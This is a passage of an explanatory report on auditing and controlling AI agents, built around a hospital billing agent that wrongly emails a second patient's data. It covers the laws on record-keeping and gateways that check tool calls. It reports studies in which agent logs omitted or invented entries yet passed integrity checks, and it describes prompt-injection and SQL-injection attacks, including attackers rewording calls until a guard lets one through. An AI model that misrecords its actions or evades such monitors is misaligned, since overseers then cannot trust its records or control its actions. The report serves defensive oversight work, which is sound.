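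A claim about every email is also much easier to refute than to confirm. One proven violation refutes it, but to confirm it, an auditor must match every external email to an approval and show that no email went unrecorded.

Zhao recommends filling in a worksheet before anyone opens the records. The worksheet states the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and how the auditor will reach a verdict. In the log above, the worksheet would expose an ambiguity in task D. The agent had read three patient records earlier that morning, so entry 7 is a violation if "after reading patient data" extends across tasks. The hospital has to decide whether it does, because no extra field in the log can settle what the rule means.

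A worksheet can't cover every future rule. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one record could be used to check policies written later. One language model condensed each of 900 agent runs into a general account of actions and outcomes, and a second used only that account to check for policy violations. The second model separated violations from compliant runs at least as well as it did when reading the full runs. However, the condensed accounts could miss evidence in long tool outputs and message texts, where the second patient's details were, so the hospital would still need to be able to retrieve the original search result and email.

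### Are there exactly five conditions?

The five conditions make a good checklist, but the claim that exactly five are necessary is weaker than it looks, because the number depends on how Nian and colleagues chose to divide the verdict. They argue that each part of the verdict needs one condition, and that any proposed sixth is either part of an existing one or a constraint on design, but they acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) starts from what a company must know to permit an action and later prove what happened, and arrives at a different five: discovery, identity, governance, attestation and supply chain. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) has three: measurable attribution of causes, traceable records, and the ability to intervene.

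A shorter list could also work. Nian and colleagues count approvals and delegation both as actions and as parts of the lifecycle, so a log that recorded every retry, approval and hand-off as a linked event could satisfy both conditions. Not every audit needs all five parts. Entry 4 breaks the hospital's rule no matter who gave the instruction, but the hospital would need to know who gave it before holding anyone responsible.

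**Privacy** is a constraint, as they say, in that an auditor could reach a sound verdict from a log that grossly invaded patients' privacy. But it can also determine whether an audit is possible. If the hospital bans patient numbers from its agent logs and keeps no other link to the patient, any rule about whose record the agent read is undecidable by Proposition 1.

Logging references instead of content can help. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes log entries that consist mostly of identifiers, labels and hashes, with the content kept in a separate store. A hash is a short code computed from the content that changes if the content changes. At the paper's illustrative 512 bytes per entry, the hospital's 200,000 daily calls would produce about 100 megabytes a day, plus the stored content. But a hash protects a short value poorly, because anyone could hash every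 possible patient number and look for a match. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) describes a way to audit privacy rules over encrypted logs, but the log must still have a table for every kind of fact in the rule. Nian and colleagues have not established which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

**Timeliness** is harder to treat as a sub-measure. The framework measures the delay between a violation and the moment someone can determine it from the record, but sets no threshold for that delay. A hospital that needed a year to assemble its logs could therefore count as auditable, though that would be too late to help much if a patient's details had gone to the wrong insurer. Evidence can also be lost in the meantime. If the hospital deletes agent logs after 30 days and the insurer complains on day 45, the logs are gone, however complete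 they were. The hospital's requirements should therefore include a retention period and a deadline for producing the record.

A more serious gap is that **integrity checks don't detect entries that were false or missing from the start**. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software running a coding agent omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 logs passed verification with a hash chain, which links entries so that later changes can be detected. Omissions also occur without interference. In 19 of 28 runs, the unmodified coding agent SWE-agent saved a record that lacked tool calls the model had made and the software had refused.

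Action coverage should catch such omissions, but calculating it requires the number of relevant actions that took place, which nobody can count from the agent's own log. The hospital needs a second record from a system the agent does not control, such as the mail server. Zhao explicitly requires independent coverage and proves, under a simple model, that no sound method can confirm a claim about every action from the agent's own records alone. A hospital could fill in all five parts from one log and still lack independent coverage, even though this condition could be counted as part of action recoverability.

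Other candidate questions concern what people do with a verdict. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, also ask how an organisation can repair an action's effects and how an affected person can challenge it. Of the 63 public papers and documents they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, 2 described recovery and 1 described a way to challenge an action. Leaving repair and challenge out of an audit verdict is defensible, but they add a field to the hospital's list, a reference number that the second patient can quote without seeing the log.

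*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds the question of why the agent acted, and argues that nobody can in general reconstruct its reasoning faithfully from stored state. Nian and colleagues treat interpretability largely as part of record fidelity. That works only if the hospital lists the agent's stated reasons among the fields it needs. The approval rule does not depend on those reasons, but they would help an investigator understand why the agent searched by surname when the claim contained a patient number.

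### Why a debugging trace is not an audit trail

A hospital may already have detailed traces of its agents. A trace is a set of timed steps, called spans, that developers use to find faults and delays. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), commercial tools capture traces, test results, token counts and response times, and in some configurations inputs and outputs. Developers can do useful work with traces of only some runs, but the run an auditor needs may be missing.

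Sampling is one reason. *Gleaner* (2026), a study of tracing in cloud software, describes samplers that favour slow or unusually structured traces. These samplers would discard one of the study's example traces, which contained a critical configuration error, because it had a success status and normal speed. The billing email would look just as routine, since the search and the email tool both worked.

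Privacy settings can remove the content as well. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, always sends usage figures to its operators, but sends prompt text and tool arguments only for users who opt in. That is a reasonable choice for a debugging tool. If the hospital did the same, it could check a rule about search terms only for clerks who had opted in.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) points out that standards such as OpenTelemetry govern how software captures and exchanges evidence, but don't ensure that a given trace has the links a diagnosis needs. The paper removes identity, decision and other signals from traces and measures which questions about the origin of a failure can still be answered. This is an experimental counterpart to Proposition 1. *ExecWeave* (2026) adds that a span may record only what an application declared. For example, a span that reads "email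 sent" does not independently establish that the mail server sent anything.

The hospital can still build its audit trail on the same tracing software, because a span can carry almost any field. It would have to switch off sampling for relevant actions, make the fields it needs compulsory, set a fixed retention period and give access to someone other than the agent's operator. Shi and DiFranzo warn that excessive logging can expose more about staff and users than a dispute requires, so the hospital should not keep everything. They suggest offering different views of the same record, so that an auditor sees policy versions and approvals while an affected patient sees only the action that involved them.

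## What the law requires to be recorded in health care, finance and government

An investigator would want more fields than any of the laws below require. Most of the binding rules in health care, finance and government make an organisation log activity or preserve certain records, but few specify which fields to record. No single rule would make the hospital link the clerk, the agent, both patients and the email. Nearly all the rules treat an agent's action like any other activity in a computer system. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, where the duty to log depends on what an AI system is for, not on whether it is an agent.

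### The audit-control rule for US hospitals

Suppose the hospital group is in the United States, where HIPAA's Security Rule governs electronic patient information. A single sentence in *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, from the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires hospitals and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use such information. It doesn't specify which fields to record, so a database log with only a time, an account name and a record number could arguably comply, provided someone examines it. The agent platform and the mail server need logs too, because patient information passes through both.

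The rule covers the billing agent because it applies to activity in a system, whether a person or software causes it. The same section allows access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights, so the rule already covered software when it came out in 2003.

It is less clear whether the shared service account complies with HIPAA, which requires hospitals to assign each user a unique name or number for tracking identity. HIPAA defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access. The clerk is clearly a user, but it is doubtful whether an agent is. Several billing agents could perhaps share an account lawfully if the hospital could still trace each request to a clerk. In the example, the hospital can't do this from the database log, which records only the account.

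Collecting logs without reading them is also a violation. In a Federal Register proposal (2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) described employees of a large provider who improperly opened patient accounts for six months and sold the details of more than 12,000 patients. HHS argued that regular log reviews could have exposed them. The proposal would require written procedures for keeping and reviewing records of activity by "persons and technology assets", wording that would more plainly include agents.

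According to the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), HHS had planned to finalize that proposal in May 2026 but has moved it to its long-term agenda, with a target of July 2027. The proposal drew more than 4,700 comments, many of them about cost. The association, which represents makers of patient-record software, estimated that compliance would take a single developer more than 12,700 hours. The current rule stays in effect in the meantime, according to HHS's page on the proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*.

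### Whether hospitals must keep logs for six years

HIPAA's six-year retention rule does not mention logs, and lawyers and auditors disagree about whether it covers them. eCFR's *§ 164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* requires a hospital to keep its security policies for six years from their creation or the date they were last in effect, whichever is later. The same period applies to a written record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires the hospital to document.

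The audit firm Schellman sets out a case that HIPAA's retention rule covers audit logs, because the rule uses the word "activity" and a January 2017 HHS newsletter described an audit trail as a record of system activity. However, a law firm's article, *How Long Must Audit Logs Be Retained* (2023), says HHS has never defined whether the details in a log count as an action, activity or assessment.

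The narrower reading fits the text better. The audit-control rule requires a mechanism that records activity, not documentation of each activity. HHS's proposals also support this reading. In 2011 it proposed a three-year retention period for the data behind a new report on access to patient records, according to the National Law Review's *HHS Issues Proposed Rule*. The 2025 proposal would let a hospital keep each type of log for a "reasonable and appropriate" time, although a footnote in the same document gives at least six years for records of staff sanctions. HHS would have had little reason to propose a flexible period if it believed six years already applied.

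But neither proposal is binding, and an investigator could still take the broader view. HHS can also bring a penalty case up to six years after a violation. A hospital that deletes its agent logs after 30 days would have trouble defending itself, even if no rule set a longer period. A sensible policy would be to keep entries about reading and sending patient records for six years and discard routine system messages sooner.

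### What patients and HHS can demand

HHS can demand a hospital's logs during an investigation. Patients have a narrower right under HIPAA's Privacy Rule to ask for an accounting of certain disclosures made over the previous six years (Maryland Health Care Commission, 2012). The accounting leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations. HHS's commentary on the original rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, records that some commenters wanted patients to have access to the full audit trail where one existed. HHS kept the exclusions because it thought they made the accounting manageable.

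In 2011, HHS tried to go further by proposing a right for patients to see who had opened their electronic records. It argued that hospitals should already have the necessary logs. *The HIPAA Accounting NPRM and the Future of Health Care Privacy*, published by Bloomberg Law, called this a misguided reading of the Security Rule, which it said did not require hospitals to track every access. The proposed right never took effect, and the rule's audit-control sentence still does not settle whether hospitals must log every access. If the critics were right, a hospital could lawfully keep logs that omit some of its agents' 200,000 daily calls.

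The exclusion for payments covers the summary the clerk asked for. It doesn't cover the second patient's record, because the hospital had no payment reason to send it to that insurer. Morgan Lewis (2011) noted that hospitals had to account for impermissible disclosures under the existing rule. The second patient could therefore ask for an accounting, and the hospital would have to give the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and the purpose. A log of database reads has none of these except a date, which is when the agent read the record, not when it sent the email.

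The breach rules require more detail. A hospital must presume that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, it assesses what the information was, who received it, whether anyone viewed it and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. If it cannot show this, it must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach.

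The insurer's own duties under HIPAA would help the hospital's case, as would the insurer's written confirmation that it had deleted the email. But the hospital cannot carry out the assessment unless it knows exactly what the agent sent. The hospital also bears the burden of proof, and the regulation reproduced in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* requires it to keep, for six years, enough documentation to meet that burden. For this email, the breach rules give the hospital a much stronger legal reason to keep the text than the audit-control rule does.

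HHS issued a final rule amending the HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing it. According to *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026), the rule aims to improve coordination of care and strengthen patients' rights over their information. Hospitals should check their procedures for patient requests against the amended text.

### Brokers and card payments

US securities brokers have far more detailed record-keeping rules. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published in eCFR as *§ 240.17a-4 Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep some core financial records for at least six years and business communications for at least three, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. They must also keep "any approvals thereof" for communications. If a broker's agent emailed a customer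 after an employee had approved the message, the firm would need to keep both the message and the approval. The hospital's approval rule was undecidable because the approval field was missing. However, Rule 17a-4 doesn't require anyone to give approval.

A broker that stores these records electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase or, under SEC amendments published in the Federal Register (2022), keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of each record. If an employee edits a stored email, the system must log the change and its date and time, and keep enough information to recreate the original. It must also record the identity of the "individual" who made the change, "if applicable". The rule does not mention software agents, so it is unclear how this requirement applies when an agent makes the edit. The rule also requires any other information needed to ensure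 that the record is authentic and reliable, which might include the agent's identity.

In Rule 17a-4, "audit trail" has a narrower meaning than it does elsewhere in discussions of agents. It covers the history of a stored record but not the conduct that produced it. A broker could preserve every outgoing email and still not know which customer files its agent had read before writing them. Storage that complies with the rule would therefore not answer the central question about the billing email.

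Brokers must be ready to provide stored records immediately to the SEC, state securities regulators and the self-regulatory organisations they belong to. If a broker relied on its AI agents' logs as required records, it would have to produce those immediately too. Many organisations in Kiteworks' 2026 survey could not produce their records of AI data access nearly that fast.

The most relevant supervisory statement on agents comes from FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) is the first of its annual reports to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The FINRA report warns that multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor what agents access, track their actions and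 decisions, and restrict their behaviour. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used.

These are only suggestions that firms "may wish to consider." But FINRA's existing rules apply to AI because they do not depend on the technology a firm uses. They include a duty to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. A broker that could not trace its agents' actions might therefore breach that duty, even if it broke no rule about agents.

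The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, specifies more exactly what each log entry must contain. It binds businesses that handle card data, mainly through their contracts with banks and card companies. Under Requirement 10, businesses must log all individual user access to card data. Each entry must identify the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the event succeeded, where it came from, and the data or system affected. Businesses must keep the logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. The bank that handles a business's card payments can ask for proof of compliance, usually an assessment that includes the logs.

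Requirement 10 would apply to the hospital if its billing agent could reach stored card numbers. The fields the requirement lists would identify the search better than the example's database log does. They wouldn't show why the agent searched, whose request it was carrying out or whether anyone had approved the email.

### US federal agencies

Federal agencies have had their own event-logging rules since August 2021, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31. It required civilian agencies to keep most types of log for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search. Agencies also had to give logs to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and to the FBI on request. These rules would apply to a veterans' hospital but not a private one.

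The memorandum arranges its requirements by type of system, such as databases, networks and cloud services, and has no category for agents. Logs would record an agent's database query the same way as a query from any other account. Such logs help trace an intruder through a network, but the memorandum doesn't require an agency to record the instruction behind the query.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance that addresses this problem more directly. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents that included questions about auditing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on managing the risks of agents, also mention planned NIST reports on "control overlays", which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Private companies can ignore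 this guidance unless a contract or regulator requires it. Federal agencies have to use the underlying catalogue, so an overlay could eventually have much more force for them.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, monitor the product after sale and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for an organisation that uses the system. A hospital that buys an agent would normally have only the second duty, while one that builds its own could have both. National authorities can demand the logs from a provider.

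The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events to log.

The billing agent is probably not high-risk. The Act's list includes emergency triage systems and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, but not ordinary billing. Because the Act classifies systems by the decisions they influence, its categories are a poor guide to how much data an agent could expose. An agent that can read every patient's billing record may have no logging duty under the Act, while a triage system with access to far less data has one.

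The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

A technical standard is supposed to supply the missing detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC were taking comments in 2025 on ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard for AI system logging. A provider that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act only once European standards bodies have adopted that standard and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a hospital buying an agent platform should write the log fields it needs into the contract.

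Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This describes official guidance better than binding law. Article 12 requires automatic logs but does not require them to be tamper-evident. HIPAA requires hospitals to protect patient information from improper alteration, which would cover a log containing such information but not necessarily one without it. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to prevent changes or keep a history of them, but only for the records it covers.

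### Why a hospital can't simply keep everything

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and may keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. These limits apply to a log with patient numbers, which is personal data about patients and usually about staff. Copying every search result into a debugging trace would be hard to justify if a patient number and a reference to the original record were enough.

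The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, but an organisation can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. So the hospital could keep an entry that it needed to defend itself over the billing email. It would have a weaker case for keeping years of full prompts on the chance that they might be useful someday. The AI Act's six-month minimum also applies only if data-protection law doesn't provide otherwise. The hospital should therefore give each field a purpose and a deletion date before it starts logging, particularly if it plans to use storage that nobody can erase.

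HIPAA gives US patients no general right of erasure, though they can ask a hospital to correct their records. It does require a form of data minimisation, because a hospital sending information to an insurer for payment must make reasonable efforts to send only the minimum necessary. This duty applies to what the hospital emails, so a complete log would not excuse it for including a second patient's information.

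Privacy law can require more detailed logs, even though it can also require smaller ones. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at a Finnish hospital had read her patient file. The hospital's system kept only the five most recent consultations and recorded which department had opened the file, not which person. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect her right to private life. A shared service account for a hospital's AI agents has a similar defect, because it identifies the group of agents but not the clerk involved.

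In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right to know when and why an organization consulted their data, but usually not which employees did so. A European hospital would therefore have difficulty answering a patient's request if its AI agents' logs didn't record why they consulted the patient's data.

### Official guidance written for agents

Singapore's media and technology regulator published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is among the first government frameworks specifically for agents. The framework is voluntary, but existing law still holds organisations responsible for what their agents do. Bengio and colleagues note that it warns of unpredictable outcomes when several agents work together. Singapore's government technology agency has separate guidance that ties risk controls to an agent's capabilities.

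China has comparable documents. An AI safety framework from its cybersecurity standards committee calls for operators of large-model services to log both system and user activity. The national computer emergency team's recommendations for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, go further and call for a complete mechanism for auditing operational logs. These documents are also guidance, as is the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

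Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. HIPAA and FINRA's rules both use a standard of reasonableness, so a regulator could cite published guidance as evidence of what a reasonable hospital or broker would have done. This is a prediction, as no regulator has yet brought such a case over an agent.

### Which duties apply to the billing email

A plain access log records which account opened which record, and when. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is too little for an agent because the credential it used doesn't show whose authority it was exercising, for what task or within what limits. Most of the duties that apply to the billing email also depend on what happened after the agent opened the records.

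| Duty | Does it apply to the email? | Would a plain access log satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA audit controls | Yes | Arguably, for the database alone and if someone reviews the log |
| HIPAA unique user identification | Yes, for the clerk | No, the shared account hides the clerk |
| HIPAA minimum necessary | Yes | No, this limits what the hospital may send |
| HIPAA accounting of disclosures | Yes, for the second patient | No, it lacks the recipient, a description of the information sent and the purpose |
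| HIPAA breach assessment and notice | Yes | No, the hospital needs the email's text and the insurer's response |
| HIPAA six-year documentation | Yes for policies and the breach assessment; disputed for logs | No, the hospital must keep those documents separately |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | No, the hospital is not a broker | – |
| PCI DSS requirement 10 | Only if the agent reached card data | No, it lacks several required fields |
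| US federal event logging | Only at a federal hospital | In part, since other systems need logs too |
| AI Act Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | No, the duties are not yet in force and probably exclude billing | – |
| GDPR breach notice and patient access requests | Only if the GDPR covers the hospital | No, it lacks the email's text and the purpose |
| FINRA, NIST and Singapore guidance on agents | No binding duty for this hospital | – |

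## Routing an agent's actions through a gateway

The legal duties around the billing email mostly concern what the hospital can show afterwards. To stop the email from leaving, the hospital needs a gateway, which is a check between the agent and its tools. The idea is about fifty years older than AI agents, and the people who first described it also described most of the ways it can fail.

### The reference monitor

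*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor" for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that the mechanism doing the checking be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

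Anderson then applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Testers had also broken into it several times.

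Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explained that a protection mechanism should be small because someone has to inspect it line by line. Normal use doesn't reveal an unwanted route to the data, because normal users don't look for one. The same applies to a gateway. If one of the hospital's agents can reach the patient database directly, bypassing the gateway, the agent still works and nobody complains.

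Saltzer and Schroeder call checking every access "complete mediation". Surapani and colleagues apply it to each tool call, whereas the common practice is to give an agent a broad credential when it starts and trust it from then on. Under complete mediation, the billing agent would still have to pass a check before running a particular search for a particular claim, even if it had a general right to use the patient database.

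Today's gateways can come close to meeting the first two requirements if they run as a separate service and the agents have no other way in. Small size is harder to achieve because many gateways also handle logins, redaction, rate limits and cost reports. Some also use a language model to judge calls, and nobody can test a language model completely. A hospital could at least keep its most important rules, such as the one about patient numbers, in a small part of the gateway that only compares fields.

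### One call, step by step

The delivery company DoorDash built a gateway for its agents' tool calls, and Kodwani and Vlasov (2026), in *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access*, describe how it handles them. At the hospital, the billing agent's patient search would go through a similar gateway like this:

1. The agent asks which tools it can use, and the gateway returns a filtered list. An outside tool server may offer hundreds of operations when a task needs five. The billing agent might get a claim lookup, a patient search and an email tool, but nothing that can delete a record.
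2. The agent calls the patient search with a surname and an admission date. The gateway authenticates the caller, in this case the billing agent acting for the clerk.
3. The gateway looks up the policy for that agent, person and tool. The hospital's policy could require every search to include the patient number on the claim.
4. The gateway allows the call, blocks it or holds it for approval. It blocks this search because there is no patient number, and the agent tries again with one.
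5. The gateway attaches the credential for the patient database to the approved call. The agent never holds this credential.
6. The gateway forwards the call and receives the result. It can inspect the result too, and stop it if it contains more than one patient number.
7. The gateway records the call and its decision. The fields it saves determine what an auditor can find out later.

Holding a call requires extra mechanisms. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that pauses the agent completely while a reviewer looks at the tool's name, its arguments and the signs of risk. The agent's software checks for a decision every two seconds and times out after five minutes. DoorDash's gateway uses a similar pause when a user has not yet connected an account that the agent needs. It asks the user to connect the account, then resumes the original call.

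Agents often carry a single token that works for every tool on every server, and if the gateway passed that token on, a malicious tool server could use it to impersonate the agent elsewhere (Red Hat, 2025). DoorDash's gateway avoids this in the credential step by attaching a credential that suits the call. Depending on the tool, this may be a token the gateway stores, the user's own authorisation or a team's short-lived credential.

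### Which rules a gateway can enforce

A gateway can only refuse calls, so Schneider's limits on enforcement apply to it. "No outside email after reading patient data" is a close relative of his rule against sending messages after reading a file. It needs the same two states, which the gateway tracks separately for each task:

| What the agent has done in this task | It reads patient data | It emails someone inside the hospital | It emails someone outside |
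|---|---|---|---|
| Has not read patient data (start) | Allow and move to the row below | Allow | Allow |
| Has read patient data | Allow | Allow | Block |

Even with a machine this simple, the hospital has several decisions to make. The gateway should move to the second row before it forwards the read, because a read that seems to time out may still have delivered the data. If the hospital runs several copies of the gateway to share the load, they need a common memory, or an agent could read through one copy and send through another. Starting again at the top row for each task is safe only if the agent keeps nothing from the previous task. Someone also has to label every tool that can return patient data, including less obvious ones such as a document search that turns up discharge letters.

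The billing agent could not do its job under this rule, so the hospital could add a third row, "a person has approved one email". In that row, the gateway allows that exact email and then returns to the second row. Nian and colleagues give a similar rule that forbids outside calls after an agent accesses a class of data, unless "sanitization" has removed the sensitive parts. A gateway can enforce this rule too, but it can confirm only that the sanitization program ran, not that it removed everything sensitive.

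Suppose the hospital wants the agent to delete its working copy of a record after finishing a claim. A gateway can't enforce this rule because the violation is a failure to act, as with the 30-day deadline for answering patients. The hospital could reword the rule as "the agent may not open a new claim until it has deleted the last record", which a gateway can enforce because the violation is now an action it can block. But an agent that never opens another claim would keep its last copy indefinitely, so the hospital would also need a scheduled job that deletes old copies.

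A gateway also has less information than the monitors Schneider analysed, because it receives only the calls that pass through it. If patient searches go through the gateway but emails do not, the gateway cannot enforce even the two-row rule.

### Where to put the check

An organisation can check an agent's actions in four main places, each with a different blind spot.

| Place | What a check there can inspect | What it misses | In the billing example |
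|---|---|---|---|
| Model traffic | Prompts, tool results on their way to the model, and the calls the model proposes | Whether a tool ran, and anything software does without the model | Could keep the records from reaching an outside model company |
| Tool traffic | The tool's name, arguments and result | The clerk's instruction, unless the agent passes it on; what the tool does internally | Could refuse a search without a patient number |
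| The agent's runtime | The instruction, the model's replies and the agent's own calls | Agents that run on other platforms | Could compare the search with the claim |
| The data store | Every query and record, whatever route the query took | The task, and what happens to the data afterwards | Could release only one record, if it has the patient number from the claim |

Some systems combine several of these. *ElephantBroker* (2026) first put rules in the model's instructions and relied on the model to follow them. It then added a runtime check that rejects a forbidden tool call before the tool runs, and a proxy that scans traffic between the agent and the model. The proxy can catch tool requests in the model's output that bypass the runtime check.

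A gateway that checks only tool calls misses what a tool does while it runs. Suppose the billing agent has a tool that runs short scripts. The gateway receives one call, "run this script", but the script may open fifty files and contact several websites. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for software engineering agents, intercepts system calls and network requests while the tool runs. It receives the tool's description and the model reply that led to the call, then allows or denies each intercepted request. A denied request fails with an ordinary permission error. Afterwards the agent receives an explanation of the denials, which can help it detect that a tool behaved maliciously.

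Vendors disagree about where the main control belongs. Kiteworks sells controls at the data layer, while companies such as Sysdig and NVIDIA sell products that monitor or confine the agent as it runs. All of these vendors have a commercial interest in the answer, but both sides have a reasonable case.

A rule in the data layer applies to every agent because every route to a patient's record ends at the database. This covers the hospital's 40 agents, which may run on three different platforms, and any others that nobody has found. Checks in the tools are often weak. Nian and colleagues report that a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64 per cent of which involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. However, the database has no information about the clerk's request, and it cannot control a record after releasing it. Saltzer and Schroeder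 called such later control "putting strings on information" and found that few systems attempted it.

The argument for putting checks in the agent's runtime is that the instruction, the model's reasoning and the resulting call are all available there. Uber's engineers concluded that an external proxy alone could not preserve the record of which person and which agents were behind a call, because that information originates in the agent's own software. But a hospital usually can't install checks inside an agent that a supplier hosts. A check that runs in the agent's process is also exposed to anything that takes over that process.

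The best rule for the billing email needs both approaches, so the two sides are less opposed than their marketing suggests. To release only the record on the claim, the database needs the claim's patient number, which only the runtime or a gateway can supply. The rule about outside email must be enforced in the tool gateway or the mail server, because the database isn't involved in sending email.

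*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the boundary of the organisation's network as another place to check, because most of an agent's effects on the outside world eventually require an outbound request. One system the paper reviews limits the detail in outgoing messages to what the task requires. For the hospital, the network boundary is most useful as a backstop for calls that missed every other check.

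### What the Aegis experiment found

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis, the gateway that pauses agents for approval, on attacks and ordinary calls. A small piece of software in the agent's program intercepts each tool call and sends it to the gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and checks it against 22 patterns for known attacks and leaks. Then it applies the organisation's own policies.

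Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test. Eleven were SQL injections, which insert malicious commands into a database query, and another eleven were prompt injections, which insert instructions for the model. The rest mostly involved shell commands and file access, and only two were attempts to send data out. Aegis has a pattern for leaks of personal information, the category closest to the billing email, but the published breakdown of the 48 attacks doesn't include that category.

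The gateway also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. All six were database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common form of SQL injection. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues measured this on a local deployment, so a gateway in another data centre would add more. Even so, the delay is small compared with the one to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond. Nian and colleagues report the same results to support their argument, but Yuan and Zhao co-wrote that paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

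At the hospital's 200,000 calls a day, an error rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 2,400 wrongly stopped calls a day. Having a person review them at one minute each would take 40 hours of work every day. The rate is also uncertain because the sample was only 500 calls. Even if those had been a random sample of the hospital's own calls, the true number wrongly stopped could plausibly be anywhere from about 900 to 5,200 a day.

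The mix of agents matters more than this statistical uncertainty. An agent that writes its own database queries would often trigger the "or" pattern, but the billing agent rarely would, because its search tool takes a patient number. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting particular tools, but this would also let through real attacks of the same form on those tools. A better first step would be for the hospital to measure its own error rate. DoorDash can run a new rate limit in "shadow mode", where the gateway lets calls through but reports which ones it would have refused. Two weeks of this would give the hospital its error rate before any clerk found the billing agent blocked.

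The 48 blocked attacks are much weaker evidence of the gateway's reliability than they appear. Yuan and colleagues took them from documented techniques and wrote the gateway's patterns to catch the same kinds of technique, so the test mainly shows that the patterns work as intended. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of all attacks, blocking all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. Future attacks will not be a random sample either, because an attacker can keep rewording a call until one version passes and then reuse it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants.

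Anderson made the same point in 1972 about "tiger teams", the groups that tried to break into military computers. A tiger team can reveal a flaw by breaking in, but its failure to break in doesn't show whether the system is secure.

Another guard, described in *Parallax* (2026), blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate calls in its default setting. The three attacks it missed were ambiguous in context: deleting a temporary file, sending data to a web address that looked like a validation service, and running a command that the guard classified as read-only. A stricter setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 36 per cent of the legitimate calls, which would be 72,000 calls a day at the hospital. A third system, Agent-Sentry, learns an agent's normal behaviour from its past runs. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, it stopped 94.3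 per cent of successful injections and let 95.1 per cent of harmless runs proceed. These tests used different attacks and different measures, so they do not show which system is best.

The billing email would probably have passed all three, because an ordinary search followed by an email to a familiar insurer fits no attack pattern. Aegis could still have stopped the search if the hospital had written a policy requiring the patient number. The test of 48 attacks did not measure how well a hospital would write such a policy.

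### Uber's gateways

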